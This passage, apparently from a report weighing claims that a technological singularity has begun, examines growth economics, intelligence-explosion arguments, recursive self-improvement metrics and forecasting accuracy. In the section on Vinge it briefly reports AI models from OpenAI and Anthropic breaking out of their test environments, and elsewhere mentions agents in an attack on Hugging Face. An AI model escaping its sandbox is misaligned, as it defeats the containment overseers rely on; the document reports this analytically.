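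His dates are less convincing than his negative results because he gets them by extending straight lines, although the theory he is testing predicts curves. In the model with an elasticity of 1.25, capital's share rises from 40% to 80% once effective capital per worker (the quantity of capital times its productivity) has grown nearly 8,000-fold. That takes about 64 years at 15% growth a year, or just over eight years if effective capital triples every year.

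### Would there be any warning?

A more serious objection is that an AI-driven change might come too suddenly to leave any early trace in economic data. In one of Nordhaus's own examples, going from two pilots per aircraft to one doubles pilots' productivity, but going from one to zero raises it without limit. If AI does 90% of a job and a person still has to do the rest, the person's speed limits output, so an economy could look ordinary until machines took over the last few tasks.

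Hanson's modes suggest the same thing. A new sector that starts at one ten-thousandth of the economy and doubles every month would still be well under 1% of output after six months, and most statisticians would never notice it. After 13 months it would be nearly as large as everything else put together.

Anthropic's economists accept a version of this point in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). They write that AI has had fairly muted effects on the labour market so far, which they think fits both a future in which those effects stay small and the very beginning of an extreme one. In their model, almost all the difference between the two futures appears after 2027.

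Nordhaus's tests can therefore reject the claim that an economic singularity is already well under way, but they are weak evidence on whether one is about to start. This objection has limits, because companies have to buy the chips, buildings and electricity that AI needs before they get the benefits. Investment should therefore change before productivity and capital's share of income do.

Recent American data fit that order so far:

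- Productivity growth has recovered without breaking any records. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour outside farming grew by about 2% a year between late 2019 and late 2025. That is better than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but roughly equal to the average since 1947.
- Capital's share has kept rising. Workers received 53.8% of the income of non-farm businesses in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. If the remaining 46.2% grew at the rate Nordhaus found, it would reach 80% in the late 2090s, so his forecast of about 2100 hardly changes.
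- Investment has changed most. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information equipment and software, about 4% of the economy, accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025. In 2026 Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* puts the AI sector at roughly 3% of output.

Heavy investment shows what companies expect, and they may be wrong. Windfall Trust describes a model used to infer a productivity gain of 170% from AI firms' spending, and warns that this figure is too high if the firms are overbuilding. Telecoms companies overbuilt in the late 1990s, when they laid far more cable than anyone needed for years. A better sign would be an unexplained rise in productivity among firms that buy AI, which is Nordhaus's test for mismeasurement applied ten years later.

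### Stripe's new year

In a letter to investors dated 19 August, Stripe's founders announced that the singularity had begun on 1 January (Stripe, 2026). They set aside "millenarian forecasts" and said they were taking seriously a large inflection they had seen in long-run trends, such as the rate at which people start companies.

Stripe had already been counting the days. In Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote* (2026), from April, a speaker announced "day 119" of the singularity, adding that this was "a bit tongue in cheek" but only a bit. He then showed a chart of new businesses on Stripe since 2019, with what he called a "parabolic rise" since January. (On a real parabola the percentage growth rate falls over time, so he presumably meant something more exciting.)

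Net revenue in the first half of 2026 was 41% higher than a year earlier. Kahn reports that incorporations through Atlas, Stripe's service for setting up companies, more than doubled and sign-ups rose 50%. The median new customer of 2026 earned 50% more than the median new customer of 2025 had at the same stage.

But Stripe's customers aren't a random sample of businesses. According to the letter, they grow faster than the economy partly because innovative firms are more likely to choose Stripe. Atlas now handles more than a quarter of Delaware incorporations, so some of Atlas's growth may come from founders who would otherwise have used a lawyer. Stripe was also growing quickly before what it calls the singularity. Primack and Lawler (2026) note in *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* that payments through its platform rose by 34% in 2025.

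Census data are a better guide because they cover firms whether or not they use Stripe. Kahn cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis that found the number of one-person firms had risen 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger ones stayed roughly flat. This supports Stripe's claim that something has changed. It also suggests the change is that one person can now run a business more easily, and many one-person businesses earn very little.

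Stripe's chart shows that new business creation jumped at the start of the pandemic and never returned to its old level, yet nobody called that a singularity. A step up to a higher level and a lasting acceleration look the same for the first few months. To tell them apart, Stripe would have to say what rate of firm creation it expects in 2027 and 2028, and what figure would make it withdraw the claim. *the silicon god delusion*, a scathing commentary on the letter, criticizes woolly notions "stated with axiomatic certainty". This is a little unfair, since Stripe calls the term fuzzy in the letter, but the letter has no threshold for withdrawing the claim.

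The founders also invite investors to imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, about ten times its present size. They note that if everyone produced as much as the average Irish person, about $100,000 a year, world output would reach 80% of that figure. The arithmetic is right, although multinational companies' profits inflate Irish output. An economy growing at an ordinary 3% a year becomes ten times larger in 78 years, so reaching a quadrillion dollars doesn't require a singularity.

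### Forty-four trillion dollars

Jack Clark of Anthropic said "The singularity is here" in an October 2026 lecture at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). The article reports that he pointed to a scenario in which American output reaches about $44 trillion by 2030.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the figure as $44.4 trillion at 2025 prices, which excludes later inflation. With inflation of 2% a year, that would be about $49 trillion in 2030 dollars. Asianet Newsable compares it with current output of $30.77 trillion and counts four years, which implies growth of 9.6% a year. If $30.77 trillion is output for 2025, as the use of 2025 prices suggests, the growth takes five years and averages 7.6% a year. Without AI, the economy in the same model grows by about 2% a year.

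Growth is not steady in the scenario. It speeds up to 15% a year by 2030, a rate at which the economy doubles in about five years. Anthropic describes two other scenarios as well:

| Scenario | US output in 2030, at 2025 prices | Gain over no AI | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $34.1 trillion | 1.6% | 40.6% |
| Substantial | $36.3 trillion | 8.3% | 43.9% |
| Extreme | $44.4 trillion | 32.4% | 54.8% |

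None of these scenarios is a prediction, as Financial Express notes in *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technical progress. Such disagreement is normal in this field, and Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, found published forecasts in which AI adds anything from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over the next decade.

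The model is an odd choice of support for a singularity because, as Korinek and colleagues say themselves, it can't produce one. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so tasks that AI can't do limit the gains from tasks it can do, as in the first row of the table on substitution. Output still gets so high because a machine can replace a person completely *within* a task. But the model covers only cognitive work and leaves out rapid progress in robots.

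The model also gives little support to Clark's main argument. He told the IMF audience that AI will speed up the whole of science, and that better science will lead to better AI. In the model, faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in the extreme scenario, because physical tasks such as laboratory work remain a bottleneck. Nearly all of the extra output comes from automating work that people already do. Korinek and colleagues think they have probably underestimated the effect of research, since they left out some of the feedback between research and automation. Anthropic adds that the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. If so, self-improvement is an assumption built into the model, and the $44 trillion can't be evidence for it.

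Even in the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% in 2030 and capital's share of income reaches 55%, short of the 20% and 80% in Nordhaus's definition of a singularity. But the scenario would be visible long before 2030, because capital's share would have to rise by three or four percentage points a year, compared with about half a point in Nordhaus's data. If the share is still close to 40% at the end of 2029, the scenario will have failed. Clark could still maintain that the singularity began in 2026, because he defines it by the pace of science.

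## Machines that improve machines: testing the intelligence explosion

Anthropic's extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. People expected something similar long before there was an AI industry. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 view that once machine thinking had started, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". By 1959 Good had suggested how this could happen, with people using a good enough machine to design a better one.

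### Good's argument

The full argument appeared in Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It has four steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities at which it far surpasses people.
3. It could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could do the same, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

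Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which was an accurate guess about how AI would develop. He declined to guess how its successors would work, because ultraintelligent machines would design them. He also said the first machine would be the last invention people need ever make, as long as it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

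Step 3 has a gap, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers filled this gap in *The Singularity* (2010). People designed the machine, and its best design is better than anything people could design, so that design is also better than the machine.

Step 4 is much weaker, because "better" sets no minimum size for each improvement. Each machine could improve on the last for ever while the improvements shrank towards nothing.

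### Chalmers's version

Chalmers restated the argument so that critics could see exactly which premise they would have to deny. He distinguishes three levels:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average person.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
- AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers's premises are that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. All three hold only "absent defeaters". Defeaters are disasters, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. Prevention is a real possibility. Shivam reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development. Chalmers doesn't count everything that stops a singularity as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion almost trivial.

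For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it faster. The second premise depends on how people first build AI. If they use a learning algorithm, they can probably improve the algorithm and get AI+. If they copy a human brain neuron by neuron, making the copy more accurate won't make it cleverer than the original.

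The third premise relies on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, which says that whenever systems become more intelligent, they get proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, machines would get there in 49 generations. But if a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting level. Chalmers himself names diminishing returns as one way the thesis could fail. It could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems aren't necessarily better designers.

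The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if it works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore limits the argument to measures that roughly match people's intuitive idea of intelligence. For readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing, he offers a version that doesn't rely on the concept. It needs only an ability, such as programming, that helps create systems with more of that ability, and a second ability that people care about and that increases with the first. This version is much easier to test, because programming is easier to measure than intelligence.

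Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which doesn't require machines to become more intelligent. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and computers become the designers. The first doubling takes two years, and the second takes one because the designers now think twice as fast. Each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into four years. In practice, chip factories would also have to double their speed each time.

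### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad made the most detailed case against these growth assumptions in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he sees no good reason to expect their intelligence to keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he finds the evidence thin.

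Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is that a small difference in ability between Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing and still couldn't have designed a computer. One example seems too little to support a claim about a hundred generations of machines.

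Bostrom offered a more detailed model in *Superintelligence*. In it, the rate at which intelligence grows equals the design effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of intelligence. If machines supply the effort and recalcitrance falls as they improve, growth is hyperbolic. In Bostrom's example, intelligence rises a thousandfold in 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. To support the assumption that recalcitrance falls, he supposed that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort was far from constant. Chip research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and companies had to spend far more on it to keep up the pace.

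Thorstad thinks good ideas get harder to find in almost every field. In the United States, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first, and says AI researchers would face the same problem.

But the chip figures are weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than they seem. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. An 18-fold fall in research productivity over that period means that each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the researchers' output, progress would have accelerated dramatically. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if the effort needed for each improvement grows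 faster than the researchers' output.

Thorstad gives a separate reason to doubt that better hardware makes better researchers. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, a 33-million-fold increase, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. Computing power grew exponentially in all five, but performance improved only linearly.

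This evidence depends heavily on the scale used to measure performance. In chess, a steady rise in rating points is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that rises exponentially. METR's time horizon, which has been doubling every few months, now looks like one, although hours of work aren't units of design ability either.

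His two remaining objections concern bottlenecks and physics. If AI could speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the rest, the whole process would get at most ten times faster. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can quickly make thousands of times more efficient. Transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits but thinks human minds are probably nowhere near them, so the limits alone don't show that an explosion would be small. Machines could also avoid the wait for factories, at least for a while, by improving only their software.

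### A condition that can be measured

The software version of the argument comes down to one number. Let S be the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a fixed set of chips, and let C be all the research done on it so far. Suppose that

S = C^r

Each time cumulative research doubles, software quality doubles r times. This formula already includes diminishing returns, which are more severe when r is lower.

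Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed amount of computing power. When S doubles, the same chips do twice as much research in a year. But to double S again, C has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of S takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The researchers are now twice as productive, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2

If r is 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much research as the last, but researchers are twice as productive, so it takes 0.89 times as long. The times form the series 1 + 0.89 + 0.79 + …, which adds up to about 9.2, so all the doublings together take about nine times as long as the first. If r is 0.8, each doubling needs 2.38 times as much research and takes 19% longer than the last, so the process keeps slowing down but never stops.

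The following table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Nearly three times as long | About 18,000 years | Never finish |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 years | Never finish |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | Never finish |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |

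This model is a version of Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor analogy, with r = 1 as the critical point. It is also the hyperbolic equation applied to software, with p = 2 − 1/r, so p is above 1 exactly when r is. Software can't improve without limit on a fixed set of chips, so the model is useful only before software reaches that limit, though ten doublings would already be an enormous change.

The values in the first and last rows come from a 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought, who put r at about 1.2, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. Their best guess implies an explosion, but across their range, a thousandfold improvement could take anywhere from under three years to longer than recorded history. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software, including the chess program Stockfish, at about 0.8, and computer vision,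 at above one.

The estimates vary so much partly because nobody has a good count of research effort. Companies seldom publish how many people work on algorithms, and researchers also got more computing power every year. If some of the improvement came from the extra computing power, an estimate of r based on the number of researchers is too high. All the estimates come from a period when people did nearly all the research, and r could fall as the easy discoveries run out.

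### Is computing power the bottleneck?

The calculation above assumes that better AI researchers need only the chips they run on. But real AI research involves experiments, many of which require training a model to see whether an idea works. If computing power is fixed, having a hundred times as many brilliant researchers might just lengthen the wait to run experiments.

Suppose that doubling the quality of the AI researchers multiplies their yearly output by 2^a, where a is below 1 because their computing power for experiments stays fixed. An explosion then requires a × r to be above 1. If r is 1.2, a must be above 0.83. If a is 0.5 with the same r, each doubling of S takes 26% longer than the last, and r would have to be above 2 for an explosion.

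People who expect an explosion reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Better researchers would also choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. Sceptics answer that some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, so the most important experiments may need models nearly as large as the best ones, which keep growing.

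Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle this in 2025 with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, which also decides the outcome in Nordhaus's model. In their basic model, the companies could replace computing power with researchers fairly easily. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments on the best AI models, computing power became a bottleneck, so the same data support either side depending on how the experiments are modeled.

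### A rolling test

An analyst could look for acceleration directly instead of estimating r. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) propose a test of what they call feedback elasticity, the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when capability rises by 1%. This is the same p as in the hyperbolic equation, so capability reaches infinity at a finite date only if p stays above 1.

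The procedure is simple:

1. Measure capability I at regular intervals with a fixed set of tests.
2. Work out the speed of progress from the difference between successive measurements.
3. Plot the logarithm of the speed against the logarithm of I for a recent stretch of data. The slope of the best-fitting line is the estimate of p.
4. Conclude that p is above 1 only if the estimate exceeds 1 by more than a set margin of error. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, the margin is about 1.64 standard errors.
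5. Move the window forward and repeat.

Jafari and colleagues did not run the test on real data, and anyone who did would have trouble getting enough. Their formula implies that an analyst would need about 125 independent measurements for an 80% chance of detecting the acceleration if the true p is 1.17 (which corresponds to r = 1.2), the measured speeds scatter by about 30%, and capability quadruples over the window. Shivam cites data compiled by *Forbes* showing that Anthropic released a new frontier model about every 60 days in 2026. At that rate, 125 models would take more than 20 years. If capability rose 64-fold over the window, about 14 measurements would be enough, but p could easily change over so wide a range.

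The choice of scale causes a more basic problem. If a capability score doubles every year from 10 to 20 to 40, p is exactly 1. Adding 10 points to every score makes them 20, 30 and 50. The system is no different, but p is now 2 in the first year, 1.5 in the second and 1.25 in the third, so the test could raise a false alarm. Jafari and colleagues say that such changes of scale don't affect p, but this is true only in the long run, once the scores are so high that an extra 10 points hardly matters. Their own scale is zero at a reference date, and zero has no logarithm, so an analyst would have to pick a constant to add.

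Existing measures yield conflicting values of p. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen in a nearly straight line since 2024, which implies a p of about 0, while METR's time horizon has grown roughly exponentially, which implies a p of about 1.

Even a reliable estimate of p above 1 wouldn't show that machines were improving machines, because companies have also been spending more on chips every year. Jafari and colleagues separate the contribution of better algorithms from those of computing power, data and energy, and only the algorithms' contribution bears on Good's argument. Estimating it would require knowing how fast AI would have improved if the other resources had stayed fixed, but they have never stayed fixed.

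A negative result needs just as much care, because with few noisy measurements the test will usually miss a p of 1.17. Jafari and colleagues therefore certify that there will be no singularity only if electrical power, memory and bandwidth also keep progress below a ceiling. But whether that ceiling guarantees anything depends on how AI would behave at capability levels nobody has observed. The certificate also rules out only growth that reaches infinity in a finite time, so a system whose capability doubled every month, which has a p of exactly 1, could pass.

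### What AI companies have measured

Most of the direct evidence comes from AI companies, particularly Anthropic. In September 2026 it published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings. If their bias stayed constant, it would affect the increase less than the individual figures, but a new model may well rate the same work differently from an old one.

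Claude's share of the research doesn't directly measure how much it speeds research up. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 35% faster. To double the speed, Claude would have to do half the work instantly, and for a tenfold speed-up, nine-tenths. The true effect could be larger because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller because Claude's work still takes time and people supervise it.

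That arithmetic fits another of Anthropic's findings. In a September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model), the company found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. This is evidence against an explosion already well under way, but it doesn't rule out a speed-up of 30% or 50%, which could be the start of an explosion or the most that AI will contribute for years.

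Shivam describes other results from Anthropic. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its codebase. In an internal test of speeding up training code, Claude Mythos Preview achieved an average speedup of about 52 times, compared with about four times for a skilled person. On an open-ended problem in AI safety research, Claude agents closed 97% of the available performance gap, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week.

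These are impressive results on tasks with a score. People chose the safety problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and Anthropic says its models are still much worse at choosing their own goals. The training-code result can't carry over fully to real projects, or Anthropic would have seen far more than a twofold acceleration. Its engineers have presumably already made most of the easy improvements to the code they use every day.

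Anthropic's frontier models at first came out at shrinking intervals, the pattern expected if r is above 1. The company took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next frontier model, then 73. The gap has since levelled off at around 60 days. The shrinking intervals would be strong evidence of acceleration if each release had been an equal step forward, but companies decide when to release a model and what to call it.

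Outside assessments have been more cautious. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the loops through which AI speeds up its own development are not yet self-sustaining. In terms of Yudkowsky's reactor, each improvement still leads to less than one further improvement of similar size. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam examined OpenAI's data and found that performance on real research tasks was flat. If he is right, rising scores on public tests are a poor guide to how much AI helps its developers. An explosion that had already begun should show up in this kind of data, but flat results don't rule out later acceleration, since a model can improve considerably before it can complete tasks that are much too hard for it.

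### One yardstick, several verdicts

People who disagree about whether the singularity has begun, such as the South African experts Sidley and Rosman, can still use recursive self-improvement as a measure. Rosman told TechCentral that it would be an important step if AI began "materially accelerating the creation of better AI". He considers the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, much less useful, because a machine that converses convincingly may be unable to improve itself. TechCentral mentions a study in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a person 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona, but only 36% of the time without those instructions. The instructions did not make the model any better at research.

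Anthropic's 80% figure is the best support for Sidley's claim that Claude will design and write its successor, but as TechCentral points out, writing code isn't the same as designing a model. Designers also have to choose the model's architecture and training data and decide how to evaluate it, so Sidley's claim is still a forecast. He also cites the attack on Hugging Face, but the agents there were pursuing a goal that people had set and didn't build a successor.

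Two computer scientists at American universities rejected Altman's declaration on similar grounds. Asked whether the singularity had arrived, Russell pointed to Altman's own forecasts and said, "No, and nor does Altman". Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville replied, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." The mathematics supports him, since progress can be very fast even when r is below 1, and it can also be fast because companies are buying more chips. Bostrom sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement.

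The economist Ajay Agrawal objected that AI systems "do not want anything" and get their purposes from people. This matters if the singularity means machines with goals of their own, as Jackson requires. Good's argument doesn't depend on machines having such goals, because a machine that designs better machines only because its owners told it to could still set off an intelligence explosion.

Rosman's most important point is that much of the evidence needed to apply the yardstick will at first be inside the companies, so everyone else will depend on what they disclose. TechCentral notes that outsiders know about the 80% figure only because Anthropic chose to release it while making the case for its preferred safety rules. It would be more useful to know how long each successive halving of the computing power needed to train a model of fixed ability took, and how much computing power went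 into experiments during that time. If the halvings came faster and faster while the computing power for experiments and the number of human researchers stayed level, Rosman would have good reason to change his verdict. Sidley would have good reason to change his if the halvings came no faster even as Claude took over most of the research.

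## The point past which people cannot predict or keep up

Vinge accepted Good's argument that machines could design better machines, and asked how this would affect people's ability to understand the world. At a NASA symposium in March 1993, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

Vinge argued that animals adapt mostly by natural selection, which tests each change on living creatures over many generations. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can imagine what would happen and drop the bad ideas. He thought machines that ran such thought experiments much faster still would leave us as far behind as we have left the lower animals. He therefore expected much faster progress once greater-than-human intelligence was driving it, and probably still more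 intelligent minds at ever shorter intervals. He called this "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

That phrase could mean any of three things:

- **Total unpredictability:** nobody can say anything about what comes afterwards.
- **Worsening forecasts:** people can still make forecasts, but the forecasts go wrong much more often.
- **Falling behind:** people can't follow events even as they happen, whether or not anyone predicted them.

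### Predicting the unpredictable

Vinge (2007) came closest to claiming total unpredictability in a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. He said that events after the singularity would be "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm", and that this made long-term thinking impractical almost by definition.

Taken literally, the claim contradicts itself, because "nobody can predict anything about that time" is a prediction about that time. Among other predictions, Vinge expected in 1993 that the new minds would communicate far faster than speech allows, and would copy and merge pieces of themselves. In 2007 he thought space settlement would probably still be important, though "embedded in inconceivabilities". If people could know nothing about that time, he would have had no grounds for these predictions, or even for saying that progress would be fast.

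The literal claim also can't be usefully tested. If it covers every forecast, a correct forecast of the next sunrise refutes it. If it covers only important forecasts, its defenders can decide afterwards which ones were important. The other two readings are about degree, so people can measure them.

### The symptoms

Vinge was more helpful when he described what people would notice along the way. The signs of approach and arrival below come from his 1993 essay, and the signs of failure come from both that essay and his 2007 talk.

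| Sign | What it would indicate | Observed by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Creative people outside science fiction struggle to imagine a believable future | Approach | Nobody has measured it |
| Automation takes ever higher-level jobs and causes real technological unemployment | Approach | The first part, yes; the second, not on a large scale |
| Radical ideas, including the singularity, quickly become commonplace | Approach | Yes, for the singularity |
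| A trigger that surprises even the researchers sets off a runaway | Arrival | Surprises, but no known runaway |
| Hardware improvement levels off because people can't automate the design work | Failure | No |
| Software remains the work of software engineers, and huge projects collapse | Failure | Partly, but less and less |
| Demand for advanced hardware falls because nobody can use it properly | Failure | No, the opposite |

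Automation has reached skilled work, most obviously programming. Vinge expected it to go further and leave productive work to a shrinking elite, but Anthropic's own economists describe AI's effects on the labour market so far as fairly muted.

The singularity has become a much more respectable subject. In June 2023, Axios' *The singularity is here, again* called it a staple of "visionary belief and fringe rhetoric" and rated the threat as minimal. Three years later, the singularity was the subject of a lecture to central bankers. This fits Vinge's symptom, but it is weak evidence. Debate about the singularity comes in waves, as Axios also pointed out, and earlier waves passed without a singularity.

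Live Science quotes Vinge's remark about a surprising trigger just before describing how AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments. The breakouts surprised the companies, but Crowcroft, the Cambridge computer scientist, blames them on poor configuration and says engineers elsewhere have kept software inside secure test environments for years. Vinge's trigger would set off an intellectual runaway within days or months, so the surprise alone is weak evidence that the breakouts were such a trigger.

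Vinge's signs that a singularity is not coming have worked less well as tests. He wrote in 1993 that without a singularity, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because design work would be too difficult to automate. Processor clock speeds have risen little since about 2005, almost when he predicted, but the cause was heat, and manufacturers kept increasing total computing power by putting more processors on each chip.

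In the 2007 talk, he imagined an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which people never learn to write the software for machine intelligence. Projects fail so badly that their owners abandon them, customers stop wanting faster chips, and manufacturers stop improving them. In his scenario, the singularity still hasn't happened by 2040. Some projects did fail like this. In 2011, for instance, the British government began dismantling a health-service computing programme that had cost billions of pounds. But companies are now buying chips as fast as they can, and AI writes much of their code.

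The evidence so far therefore counts heavily against the Age of Failed Dreams. It is much weaker support for the singularity, because anyone who expected AI to become a very useful technology would have predicted most of the same things.

### Are forecasts getting worse?

People have always made bad forecasts. Long before modern AI, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' political forecasts and found that those looking about five years ahead did little better than chance. If worsening forecasts are the sign of a singularity, a test has to show that forecasting errors are growing, not just that they are large.

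Forecasters have misjudged the progress of AI itself. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, asked specialists and "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, about the coming years. In 2025 it compared their answers with events. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

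The scenario *AI 2027* erred in the other direction. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025 and graded its predictions for that year in early 2026. The group found that progress on the quantitative measures had been roughly 65% as fast as predicted, though most of the qualitative predictions were on track. It was grading its own predictions, but it had little reason to make them look less accurate than they were.

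Neither comparison shows that errors are growing, because forecasts of AI were already far off several years ago. In 2021, professional forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. That miss, on a one-year forecast, is at least as striking as the later ones. The three exercises also used different questions and periods, so they can't show a trend.

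Surprise is even harder to interpret. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers thinks AI rose within a year from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher, and the speed surprised him. His judgement of the mathematics deserves respect, but without a forecast he wrote down beforehand, nobody can say how large his error was or whether another year would have surprised him less.

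A proper test would be to ask forecasters the same kinds of question every year and score their answers. One standard measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. If forecasters scored 0.12 on one-year questions in 2026 and 0.20 in 2029, they would have lost more than half their advantage over guessing.

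The test would need a few precautions:

- Some years are harder to predict than others, so the forecasters should compete against a simple rule, such as "next year will be like this one". If the rule does worse while the forecasters hold steady, the world is changing faster but people can still foresee it.
- The questions should cover prices, elections and medicine as well as AI. Vinge claimed that people's models of the world would fail, not only their models of AI companies.
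- Unaided people and people using AI should have separate scores, because a machine clever enough to upset old forecasts might also make better ones.

### What Clark told the IMF

*In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) defines the singularity as a future in which AI speeds up science and technology so drastically that people find it hard to keep pace. Clark gave the lecture in Bangkok on 17 October and said that the evidence of 2026 had convinced him that this had begun.

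He started from the decline in research productivity. For half a century, most countries have employed more and more researchers and got less from each. AI might reverse this, and he offered examples from several fields:

- In mathematics, AI systems have proposed solutions to famous problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, and often supplied the core insights.
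- In biology, researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find drug candidates. Some drugs that are largely AI designs are already in trials.
- In robotics, AI can increasingly operate laboratory equipment remotely.

The mathematical examples are impressive evidence of ability, but mathematics needs no laboratory, patients or factory, so it is a poor guide to the pace of science as a whole. The biological examples show that AI can contribute at several stages of research, but not that the whole process has become faster. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. AI could multiply the number of candidates without much increasing the number of approved drugs. Robots might help with the laboratory work, but they can't shorten a trial that has to check whether patients stay well for five years.

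Output can grow much faster than progress. Clark said that researchers at his company, Anthropic, now produce almost ten times as much code as in its first four years. Yet as of September, the company had found no sustained doubling in its rate of progress that it could attribute to AI.

He also expected the main effect to come later, saying that science as a whole should speed up "in the coming years". His claim that the singularity has begun therefore rests on early examples and a forecast of what they will lead to.

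Drug approvals per billion dollars of research, which fell for decades, would be one good test of Clark's forecast. If they are no higher in 2032 than in 2025, and researchers in other fields are still getting less from each hour of work, he will have been wrong about science as a whole. He would also be wrong if science sped up and people kept pace without much trouble, because his definition requires both the speed and the difficulty of keeping up.

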